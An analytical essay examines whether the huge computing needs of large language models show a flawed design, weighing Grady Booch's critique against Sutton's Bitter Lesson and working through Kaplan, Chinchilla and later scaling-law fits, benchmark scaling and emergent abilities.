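# Does the need for extreme scale show that an AI architecture is wrong?

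## The argument from resources, and the case against it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have improved mainly because developers built bigger networks and trained them on more text with more computing power. Each round has cost more than the last. Some engineers now argue that a design that needs so many resources is probably the wrong one. Others answer that more computing power still makes the systems better, and that AI has usually advanced this way.

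Grady Booch, an IBM Fellow and co-creator of UML, a standard notation for diagramming software, has stated the first view most bluntly. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking up to $7 trillion from investors for a chip project. *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) put that sum at 13 times the previous year's global chip sales. In an opinion piece for The Hill, *Is OpenAI’s Sam Altman’s future worth $7 trillion?*, the policy analyst Vincent Carchidi quoted Booch calling the broader trend a "clear sign that contemporary AI has chosen the wrong architecture."

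Carchidi quotes only that clause, but Booch gives some of the reasoning behind it in a podcast interview from December 2024. In Coconote's machine transcript, *Insights on Software Engineering Evolution*, he says that scaling will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities). He then criticizes Elon Musk's promises of self-driving cars, and adds that if he has to build a nuclear power plant to build his systems, "I'm probably doing the wrong architecture."

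### What the computing pays for

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

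The running score is the loss, the model's average prediction error. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came at place *i*, then over *N* tokens

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Scaling laws are usually fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to the size of the network, the amount of training text and the amount of computing. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30. A given fall in loss doesn't show how much better the model will be at medicine or mathematics.

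Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. For each position in a text, a transformer scores how relevant the other positions are and mixes in information from them according to those scores, an operation called attention. During training, it can process all the positions in a passage at once. That suits graphics chips, which can do many matrix multiplications fast, as MacKenzie explains in *AI's Scale* (2026).

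Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training or running a model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a network with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the compute. MacKenzie cites Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research institute Epoch AI, who calculate that the compute used in state-of-the-art training runs has grown four- to fivefold every year since the early 2010s. Running the model also takes compute, and the amount grows with the number of people who use it.

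### What Booch means by architecture

In the 2024 interview Booch defined architecture as the significant design decisions that shape a system's form and function, with significance measured by the cost of changing them. By this definition, a bank's decision to keep every account on one central machine counts as architecture because it is hard to undo, unlike the colour of a button on its website, which the bank can change in an afternoon.

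Machine-learning researchers normally use "architecture" more narrowly, to mean the design of the network, such as how many layers it has and how the positions in a text exchange information. The transformer is an architecture in this sense. Booch's definition is much broader. It includes the decisions to learn by predicting text and to store what the system has learned in parameters rather than in records a person can inspect, as well as the choice of other programs to connect to the network.

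Early in 2023 Booch held a written dialogue with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a fellow sceptic about language models. In the text that Marcus published, Booch says of the gap between present AI and a synthetic mind, "This is a problem of architecture", not of scale or hardware. In his view, researchers have made good progress on the pieces, such as learning and reasoning, but don't know how to assemble them into a whole. He also describes the transformer as a common design pattern, and thinks the appearance of such patterns shows that the field is maturing. So one could accept Booch's verdict and keep the transformer as a component. His own system, Self, similarly combined neural networks with symbolic parts (explicit rules and facts), and his team tried it with NASA on a humanoid robot.

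By late 2024 Booch was also unhappy with the network itself, whose layers he found simple compared with the human cortex. But his claim is still best read in the broad sense of "architecture", which makes it easier to defend and harder to test. If a developer connects a language model to a search engine and a program that checks proofs, and the combination does much better, the broad architecture has changed while the narrow one has stayed the same. Booch and the people who built the model could both count the result as support for their side.

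### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the argument from resources runs:

1. To improve much further, present AI systems need enormous increases in computing, power and money.
2. A system of sound design would not need such increases to do the same thing.
3. Therefore the design of present AI systems is wrong.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 is fairly well supported, though the $7 trillion is poor evidence for it. That figure was a reported fundraising target for chip-making capacity, and the world might want many chips simply because many people use the product. Premise 1 needs evidence of the resources required for each improvement. MacKenzie quotes a February 2025 blog post in which Altman writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it." On a logarithmic curve, each equal improvement multiplies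 the resources required by the same factor, so if one step takes ten times the resources, the next takes a hundred times the original amount. Altman, whose plans Booch was attacking, presents this as good news because the gains keep coming, but it is also what premise 1 claims.

MacKenzie reports that Citigroup estimates worldwide AI investment from 2025 to 2030 at $7.8 trillion, which is more than the figure that caused the outcry in 2024.

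The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which Booch does little to support. To know that a sound design would need fewer resources, one needs a point of comparison. This could be an existing system that does the same job with fewer resources (the human brain is the usual candidate), a rival design that has beaten the current one with the same resources, or an independent estimate of how much computation the job requires. Without any of these, premise 2 just restates the conclusion.

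Booch did say "probably", and that word suggests a weaker and better argument. Call the observation of huge resource needs *R* and the hypothesis of a wrong design *W*. Then

odds of *W* after seeing *R* = odds of *W* before × P(*R* | *W*) / P(*R* | not *W*)

The strength of the argument depends on the last term, the chance that even a sound design for this job would need extreme resources. To use invented numbers, if 90 percent of wrong designs and 10 percent of sound ones would need a power station, then observing that a design needs one multiplies the odds that it is wrong by nine. If 60 percent of sound designs would need one too, the odds are multiplied by only one and a half, which is weak evidence. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because nobody has built a general intelligence by any method.

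### Too expensive, or incapable?

"Wrong architecture" can also mean two different things. Let C_A(*g*) be the compute that architecture A needs to reach goal *g*. On the efficiency reading, A can reach the goal but needs far more compute than some rival B, so C_A(*g*) is finite but much larger than C_B(*g*). On the ceiling reading, A cannot reach the goal at any scale, so no finite C_A(*g*) exists.

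Someone who holds the efficiency reading should look for B, build it, and measure how much compute it saves. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. Someone who holds the ceiling reading can ignore B, but must identify an ability that the goal requires and that doesn't improve as compute increases, and give a reason to expect that to continue.

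A system's cost is evidence of how efficient it is, but almost no evidence of whether its abilities have a ceiling. A pocket calculator is cheap to run, yet no number of them will ever write a sonnet. A system whose gains follow Altman's logarithm has no ceiling, because the logarithm grows without limit, but further gains become more and more expensive. In an intermediate case, the goal is reachable in principle but needs more electricity than the world can generate. That looks like a ceiling in practice, but cheaper chips would help with it, whereas they would do nothing about a true ceiling.

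Booch moves between the two. The power-plant remark is about efficiency, while his statement in the same interview that scaling will not produce AGI is about a ceiling. So is his more recent claim, made in February 2026 on the Oxide and Friends podcast episode *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch*, that large language models are "architecturally incapable of abductive reasoning", which is reasoning from an observation to the theory that would best explain it. His reason is that the models have no theory to build from. This claim doesn't rely on the resource argument because, if true, it would apply equally to a model that needed very little computing power.

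Booch also does not think the architecture is wrong for everything. On the same podcast, he expected coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude to change software engineering as much as compilers did. In a September 2025 post, he sharply distinguished the architecture of systems whose output must always be exact from that of systems whose output need only be good enough. A claim that an architecture is wrong therefore has to specify what it is wrong for. Booch usually means that it is wrong for building a mind like ours, and evidence that language models write good software does not settle whether he is right about that.

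### The tower made of brick

The argument rests on an engineering intuition, which the writer Venkatesh Rao illustrates with a skyscraper in passages quoted in Belshaw's *Scaling AI requires 'muddling through'*. Rao says that a 2,500-foot skyscraper can't be built with brick and mortar but can be built with reinforced concrete. He compares training GPT-style models in data centres ten or a hundred times larger to building the Burj Khalifa out of brick. Reinforced concrete works because it deliberately combines two simple materials, steel bar and cement, and Rao wants AI to combine its elements in the same way, including embodiment and a sense of time.

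This analogy is about a limit, whereas Booch's power plant is about waste. It is persuasive because we know so much about brick. The load at the foot of a wall grows with the wall's height but the strength of the brick does not, so an engineer can calculate in advance roughly how high the wall can go before it fails. We also know that reinforced concrete can go higher, because people live and work in towers made of it. But no theory predicts the scale at which a transformer will fail, and no rival architecture has got as far. The analogy assumes that transformers have such a limit and that another architecture can pass it, and these are the two things the argument most needs to establish.

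To his credit, Rao gives a specific mechanism. He expects the problems of moving data and managing memory, already very hard, to become insurmountable at larger scales. At the growth rate MacKenzie cites, training runs become ten times larger in less than two years and a hundred times larger in about three. They have grown a hundredfold several times since 2012, and no problem of this kind has stopped that growth. This is evidence against Rao's prediction, although such a problem could still stop growth at larger scales.

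A more modest engineering argument survives these objections. In his own reply to the $7 trillion plan, Marcus relays a point from the investor and former chief executive Phil Libin that the field is changing too fast for anyone to know which chips it will need, so one should get something real working first and scale it afterwards. Libin is glad that Sony never persuaded the world to put a comparable fortune into factories for Betamax, the video format that lost to VHS. This argument requires only that the present design might be wrong. Booch's own definition strengthens it, because building trillions of dollars' worth of factories for one kind of chip would be extremely expensive to reverse, which would make it a major architectural decision.

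### When a large bill has meant a bad design

If Booch's inference is sound, large resource needs should have been a sign of bad design in the past. Booch is a historian of computing as well as an engineer, and his interviews include many cases. Some support the inference and others count against it.

The example that best supports him is the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that reasoned with hand-written if-then rules, because their difficulty with scale was a symptom of their design. He told The Pragmatic Engineer, a software podcast, in February 2026 that they failed because they did not scale, and that nobody could build an inference engine that did anything useful with more than a few hundred rules. Special hardware from the period, such as the Lisp machine, did not save the approach.

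Subroutines, by contrast, used more machine time but were the better design, because people could not manage large programs without them. Booch says in the 2024 interview that some programmers in the 1950s opposed them because each call added two or three machine instructions, and machine time was precious. Early compilers drew the same complaint from programmers who were sure that no machine could write code as tight as theirs.

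SAGE, the American air-defence system of the 1950s, is a harder case. On the Oxide podcast, Booch repeats an estimate that it occupied perhaps 30 percent of all software engineers in the United States. By his test, SAGE looks like a huge mistake. Yet it stayed in service until the 1980s, and Booch treats it as a forerunner of modern distributed computing. It was expensive, but its task was also enormous. However, Booch also blames SAGE for helping to set off the "software crisis", when demand for software outran anyone's ability to build it reliably, so perhaps some of the expense came from poor methods.

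Researchers once wrote off neural networks themselves as a dead end. Booch recalls that one early artificial neuron took about five vacuum tubes, and that a British report concluded the money was being spent on something that did not work. He says researchers lacked both the computing power for large networks and the concepts to know what to do with them. Anyone who applied the argument from resources then would have rejected the family of methods that later prevailed.

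These cases differ much more in how their resource needs changed as the work grew than in how large those needs were. A subroutine call added a small fixed overhead, which faster machines made negligible. With expert systems, adding rules stopped improving results. Language models fit neither pattern well. More compute still improves them, but each equal improvement takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before.

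### The Bitter Lesson

The strongest reply to Booch reverses his inference. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward), made the case in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over seventy years, he argues that general methods that exploit computation have ended up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. In his account, researchers repeatedly put what they know about a subject into a program. This helps at first, and they find the work satisfying, but progress levels off and a cruder approach overtakes them by using more search or more learning. The underlying cause is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use ten times as much will eventually have it.

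Chess is his first case. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, though the Go programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. Speech recognition moved from hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract to statistical models, and then to deep neural networks, which contain still less human expertise. In computer vision, researchers once programmed machines to look for edges and other features they had devised, but modern networks learn their features from examples.

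The pattern was strong in the vision case, which MacKenzie describes. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network, AlexNet, in an annual image-recognition contest. It ran on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom, and its error rate was 40 percent lower than that of the best conventional rival. Hinton later recalled that in earlier years, when other methods worked slightly better, his group supposed that it lacked the right algorithms. "It turned out it was mainly a question of scale," he said. The group had in effect blamed its design for its poor results and, by his account, was mostly mistaken.

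Sutton's history suggests a reason to see high spending as a good sign. Nobody spends trillions on expert systems, because after a few hundred rules, more money stopped improving them. Only a method that keeps turning compute into performance can attract spending on the present scale. In the terms used earlier, P(*R* | not *W*) might be high, perhaps higher than P(*R* | *W*), in which case Booch's observation counts against his conclusion.

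The obvious objection is that the design also changed in every one of these cases. Go programs needed learned evaluation as well as search. Speech recognition changed methods twice. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and it also depended on ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures that some 49,000 online workers had helped to label. Booch himself describes the rise of deep learning as a "perfect storm" of data, hardware and algorithms. Compute was necessary each time, but these cases don't show that it would have been sufficient with the older designs.

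I think the objection is right about the transformer but doesn't refute most of Sutton's point. His lesson favours whichever design makes the best use of growing computation. In 2026 that may be the transformer, but if a better design appears, the lesson will apply to that instead. The lesson counts much more strongly against Booch's preferred alternative, because a system like Self, with separate parts that follow its designers' theories of how a mind works, is close to what Sutton warns against.

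A second difficulty is that Sutton's argument relies on computation getting cheaper, but training compute has grown faster than prices have fallen. Under the classic form of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, the same budget buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year. Training compute has grown at least fourfold a year. Developers must fill the gap of nearly threefold a year with more chips, longer runs and better use of each chip, and this part of the growth requires outside investment and new power stations. The historical cases in *The Bitter Lesson* mostly depended on falling prices, so they offer much less guidance about what happens when an industry spends more to scale faster than prices fall.

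## How much computing each improvement costs

The first premise of the argument from resources is that current AI systems need enormous increases in computing to get much better. Researchers have measured how large those increases are for one kind of improvement, a lower loss.

### Power laws

Their results take the form of a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. In the simplest version,

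L = k / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, k is a constant and α is the exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls. Every tenfold increase in C divides the loss by 10^α, wherever one starts. If α were 1, ten times the compute would cut the loss to a tenth. If α were 0.5, it would cut the loss to about a third.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found much smaller exponents. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The exponent was 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for training text and 0.050 for compute, as long as nothing else was in short supply. With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence to the many orders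 of magnitude over which it held, rather than to these small exponents. That range let developers forecast the loss of a very expensive model from a few cheap ones.

To halve the loss under this law, one has to multiply the compute by 2^(1/0.05), which is 2²⁰, or about a million.

Kaplan's formula has no floor, so its predicted loss keeps falling towards zero as compute grows. The paper notes that the real curve must flatten out before reaching zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "My sister's name is", even a perfect predictor has to spread its probability over many names, so some loss remains.

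Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. Working at DeepMind, they trained more than 400 transformers, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that an ideal predictor of this kind of text would still have.
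- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the network grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training. B and β do the same work for text as A and α do for parameters.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

This formula has no term for compute, but compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. The best split is the one at which one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more tokens. If the developer keeps to that split while the budget grows, the two extra terms shrink together, and their sum falls as a power law in compute with the exponent

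αβ/(α + β) = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

Halving the part of the loss above the floor therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times the compute.

### Why ninety is not better news than a million

The two figures differ so much because they refer to different reductions in loss. Multiplying the computing by a million halves the whole loss, while multiplying it by ninety halves only the part above the floor, which is small in a large model.

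Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind built to test the formula, took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train. With that budget and the recommended split, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.24 = 1.93, and the floor of 1.69 makes up nearly nine tenths of it. Ninety times as much compute would lower the loss to 1.81, a fall of 6 percent. Under Kaplan's law, a 6 percent fall would take less than four times the compute. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different text and tokenized it differently, but at this scale DeepMind's formula clearly predicts slower progress, even though its headline figure is smaller.

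Kaplan's models were small, and their losses were far above any floor. At such high losses, a curve that will later flatten looks much like a straight line on a logarithmic plot. With the published DeepMind constants, the two laws have the same slope at a loss of about 2.5, and below that the curve with the floor is flatter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, recommends treating a scaling law as a local description of a set of experiments instead of a universal theorem. Extrapolating Kaplan's line by another factor of a million, for example, would take Chinchilla's loss well below the estimated floor.

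The constants have also changed since 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's raw data, so they recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in a chart in DeepMind's paper. Fitting the same formula to these points gave a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. They had doubted the original fit partly because its error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. DeepMind's paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when one raises a hundred billion tokens to that power, and the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. The original team confirmed that the program had stopped too early.

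With the corrected constants, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90. But the corrected floor is also higher, so each halving lowers the loss by less.

| Fit | What halves | Exponent for compute | Compute needed | Fall in total loss at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | The whole loss | 0.050 | About 1,000,000 times | 50% |
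| Hoffmann and colleagues | The part above 1.69 | 0.154 | About 90 times | 6% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | The part above 1.82 | 0.178 | About 49 times | 4% |

With the 2022 constants, the 4 percent fall in the last row would take only about 13 times the compute. So the correction raises the estimated compute needed for further progress from Chinchilla's scale, even though it lowers the figure for halving. The floor is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor. The estimates also depend on the form of the equation. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula that combines Kaplan's and DeepMind's. It finds that DeepMind's formula does about as well as the combined one on distant extrapolation when both are fitted to a full grid of training runs, but has about six times the error when both are fitted to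 a sparser set.

A developer can also waste a lot of compute when nothing is wrong with the network. Kaplan's team had advised putting most of any new compute into bigger networks, partly because they used a single training schedule for runs of every length, which made shorter runs look worse than they were. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. By the 2022 formula, a transformer with a better split between parameters and tokens would have reached Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute. At least some of the extreme compute use in 2021 therefore came from how developers chose network size and training data, not from the architecture in the narrow sense.

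### Ord's case that the returns are poor

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord interprets these curves as bad news. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so by Kaplan's law the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. He notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. He says that in computer science, requirements that grow this steeply usually mean that a problem is intractable or that the method is close to brute force. He cites Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, but argues that they lower the compute curve without making it less steep. He calls the result "poor but predictable scaling" and thinks there may be a learning architecture that improves much more with added compute.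 That is close to Booch's conclusion, though Ord offers it only as a possibility.

In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Ord says that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. If "remaining error" means the loss that a better predictor could avoid, the multiplier should be between about 50 and 90. If it means the whole loss, a model like Chinchilla cannot halve it with any amount of compute. Neither could any other design, if the formula's interpretation of E is right, because the minimum loss, E, is a property of the text.

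His measure of accuracy is also one of several possible choices. In his essay's example, loss falls from 6 to 3, which doubles accuracy on his scale. But a loss of 6 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20, which is a twentyfold improvement. The compute required is the same on either scale, so whether "poor" is the right word depends on how one measures the benefit.

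Even a much better learner might need a lot more compute for each improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues compare their exponents with a theoretical value of ½, which for the text term is the best rate one could expect from this kind of training. If both exponents reached ½, the exponent for compute would be 0.25, and halving the avoidable loss would take 16 times the compute, which is much less than 49 or 90 times but still a steep increase. Some of the steepness seems to come from learning from samples in general, which makes it weaker evidence against the transformer in particular. These fits don't explain what sets the exponents.

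Ord's main point still holds. On any of these curves, each equal reduction in loss requires multiplying compute by a larger factor than the last, and the factor keeps growing as loss nears its floor.

### Altman's case that the returns are good enough

Altman accepts the steep curve but points to two other trends in his February 2025 post, *Three Observations*. He writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

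The logarithm fits the evidence fairly well. A power law with a very small exponent is almost a logarithm. Under Kaplan's law, three successive tenfold increases in compute remove 10.9, 9.7 and 8.6 percent of the original loss, while a logarithm would remove equal amounts. Tests of ability provide similar evidence. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while compute grew exponentially. For models that do not reason at length before answering, the rise was only 6 points a year, so the index reflects changes in method as well as compute.

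Altman's figure for falling costs is harder to assess. He says the price per token dropped about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is more than fortyfold a year, so either the example is unusual or his tenfold rate is a cautious average. These are also the prices customers pay to use a finished model. They show how affordable an existing level of ability has become, but premise 1 is about the cost of reaching the next level.

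The claim about value matters most because it determines whether ever larger investments make sense. If intelligence is I = ln R, where R is resources, and value grows exponentially with intelligence, as e^(kI), then value equals R^k. If k is greater than 1, doubling the resources more than doubles the value, and ever larger investments make sense. If k is less than 1, value still grows exponentially with intelligence, but each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. Faster-than-exponential growth would eventually justify larger investments in either case, but the post contains no measurement of it. The post also doesn't define a unit of intelligence separate from resources, so nobody can check how much value each unit adds.

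Ord concedes that financial returns may scale much better than technical measures. So the two men mostly agree about the curve but disagree about how much each improvement along it is worth. The value of an improvement depends on what a lower loss lets a model do.

### What a lower loss buys

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a mathematics problem, and that a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1 percent to giving it 90 percent. The model has gone from useless to good at mathematics, but its loss has fallen by only 0.0045, about a quarter of one percent of a loss near 2. Now suppose that half of all tokens are boilerplate, such as legal notices and website menus, and that the model raises its probability of predicting those tokens correctly from 50 to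 55 percent. Its loss falls by 0.048, about ten times as much, although it has not improved at mathematics.

Gopher and Chinchilla come close to the first case. By the 2022 formula, their losses were about 1.99 and 1.94, a difference of 3 percent. But on MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Comparing benchmark scores with compute is more direct than using the loss. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, which covers models up to early 2025, reports that among models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, each tenfold increase in compute came with a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the gain was about 17 points, though with far more scatter. Newer models scored higher than older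 ones trained with the same compute. The comparison left out many of the strongest models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute they had used.

A rate in points per tenfold increase can't hold for long, because scores stop at 100 percent. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose an S-shaped law instead:

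−ln Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the benchmark score, adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero, and A and α differ between benchmarks. On an invented benchmark with α = 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute roughly halves −ln Q, which is the same as taking the square root of the score. A model that starts at 1 percent therefore goes to 10, 32, 56, 75 and then 87 percent. These gains are 9, 22, 24, 19 and 12 points, so projecting from the first would underestimate later progress, while projecting from the middle ones would overestimate it.

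The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the law to the runs that used less compute, then used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 points in the worst case, a set of school mathematics problems. That is good accuracy, but over a much smaller increase than the 70 times that separated one GPT generation from the next. The law also held only for a fixed training recipe. When the team trained models on general web text alone, it still predicted scores on general questions, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance however much compute was used.

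In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them. On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed noise or no trend. The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text looked better when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but models trained on a rival collection looked better when they measured it on computer code.

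These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. The Apple team used well-known benchmarks, kept the training data fixed, and fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. With similar controls, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that on each task, small models of every size tested fell on a single curve, with ability rising steadily as loss fell. Lourie and colleagues also accept that models with equal loss tend to perform equally well. So loss is a decent guide to task performance within one training recipe, for tasks the model has begun to learn. It is a poor guide across recipes, and a worse one for tasks on which models still score no better than chance.

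### Sudden abilities

Tasks of this last kind have caused a long dispute. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which seemed absent in smaller models and then appeared abruptly in larger ones. A year later Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look abrupt. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If its chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, its score rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent.

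This explains some of the reported cases. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it does not explain all of them, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside the networks during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports abrupt gains even in the probability a model gives the correct token, which involves no pass mark. In that work, intervening on a small set of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which other positions to use, could make an ability appear earlier than it otherwise would have.

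A network can gain abilities suddenly even while its loss falls smoothly. One hypothesis, the quantization model, is that a network learns thousands of separate skills, each abruptly and at a different time, and that the average over so many small jumps looks smooth. If that is right, Kaplan's and DeepMind's formulas can predict how much computing a lower loss requires, but not how much any particular skill requires. It would also weaken one kind of evidence for a ceiling on what transformers can learn, because a flat score at today's scale could mean either that they will never learn the skill or that they have not learned it yet.

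## Whether slow returns come from the data or from the network

According to the fits in the last section, halving the avoidable part of a language model's loss takes roughly 50 to 90 times as much compute. This is evidence against the transformer only if another design would need less. Another design could need less in two ways, which have very different consequences at large scale.

Write the loss above the floor as

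L − E = k / C^α

with the same symbols as before, and suppose that the exponent, α, is 0.15. Each halving then takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100 times the compute. Now imagine a cheaper design that reaches every result with a tenth of the compute. It has a smaller k but the same exponent, so each halving still takes about 100 times whatever its developers have already spent. A steeper design, with an exponent of 0.30, needs only about 10 times as much for each halving. The table compares them in rounded figures, assuming that the steeper design starts level with the present one.

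| Loss above the floor | Present design | Cheaper design | Steeper design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| One half | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| One quarter | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| One eighth | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

One new design has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 over the present design at every scale, while the steeper design's gain grows tenfold with every halving. After one halving both gains are 10, so a test at that scale could not distinguish the two designs. After three, the steeper design needs a hundredth of the compute that the other new design does.

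If the exponent is a property of the data, even the best possible architecture would need a hundredfold increase for each halving, so that need would not be evidence that the present architecture is wrong. If the exponent depends on the network, there could be a design whose advantage keeps growing with scale, and Booch's suspicion would be worth acting on.

### The same slope in different networks

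Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu reported the first broad evidence on this in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained leading networks of the time for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large samples of data. They roughly doubled the sample at each step and searched for the best network size each time. In every field, error fell as a power of the amount of data, and better networks lowered the error but did not change the exponent.

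The slope varied between fields, with exponents from 0.07 to 0.35, so halving the error took from 7 to 20,000 times as much data. Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would require four times or twice as much. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), projected that language would need the most data because its exponents were the smallest.

This pattern suggests that slow returns come from the data, but the translation results complicate that explanation. Two networks of fixed size approached a plateau with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. When the team instead chose the best size for each amount of text, as developers do, the exponent was only 0.128. So the exponent depends partly on how researchers choose the network's size. The team also tested only networks that experts in 2017 already considered good, which may be a narrow sample of what is possible.

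### Dividing up a surface

A photograph of a chair may have a million pixels, but if only the camera angle and the brightness of the lamp vary, two numbers specify each picture. The pictures then lie on a two-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible images. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) suppose that a trained network finds such a surface, of some dimension d, in its data and uses its parameters to divide the surface into patches. The exponent follows in four steps.

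1. Dividing the surface into patches of width s takes about 1/s^d patches. A network with N parameters can fit about N patches, so s is about 1/N^(1/d).
2. Inside each patch, the network approximates the right answer with a linear function, which can slope but not bend. If the true function is smooth, the gap between the two is proportional to s².
3. The loss depends on the square of that gap, so it is proportional to s⁴.
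4. The loss therefore falls as 1/N^(4/d).

When d = 8, the exponent is 0.5, and halving the loss takes four times as many parameters. When d = 53, the exponent is about 0.075, and halving the loss takes nearly 10,000 times as many.

Sharma and Kaplan first tested this on artificial data whose dimension they could control. A fixed, random "teacher" network computed answers from 2 to 19 inputs, and "student" networks of many sizes learned to imitate it. They measured d separately, using the distances between neighbouring points in the students' internal activity, and the result closely matched the value implied by the exponent. A simple image classifier also fitted well.

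The results for language did not fit an exponent of 4/d, where d is the dimension. The exponent of 0.076 for GPT-type models implies a dimension of about 53, but the dimension measured in a small GPT-2 was at least 90. These results are still consistent with the theory, which strictly says only that the exponent is at least 4/d. But a lower limit is much less useful than a prediction, and the method of measuring dimension becomes unreliable above about 20.

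In another of their experiments, the student networks did better than the simple formula predicts. The teacher's answer was the sum of two parts, one with three inputs and the other with six. The whole surface had about nine dimensions, but the exponent was close to the one expected for the six-input part alone, because the students could learn the parts separately. The exponent therefore depends on how much of the data's structure the network learns.

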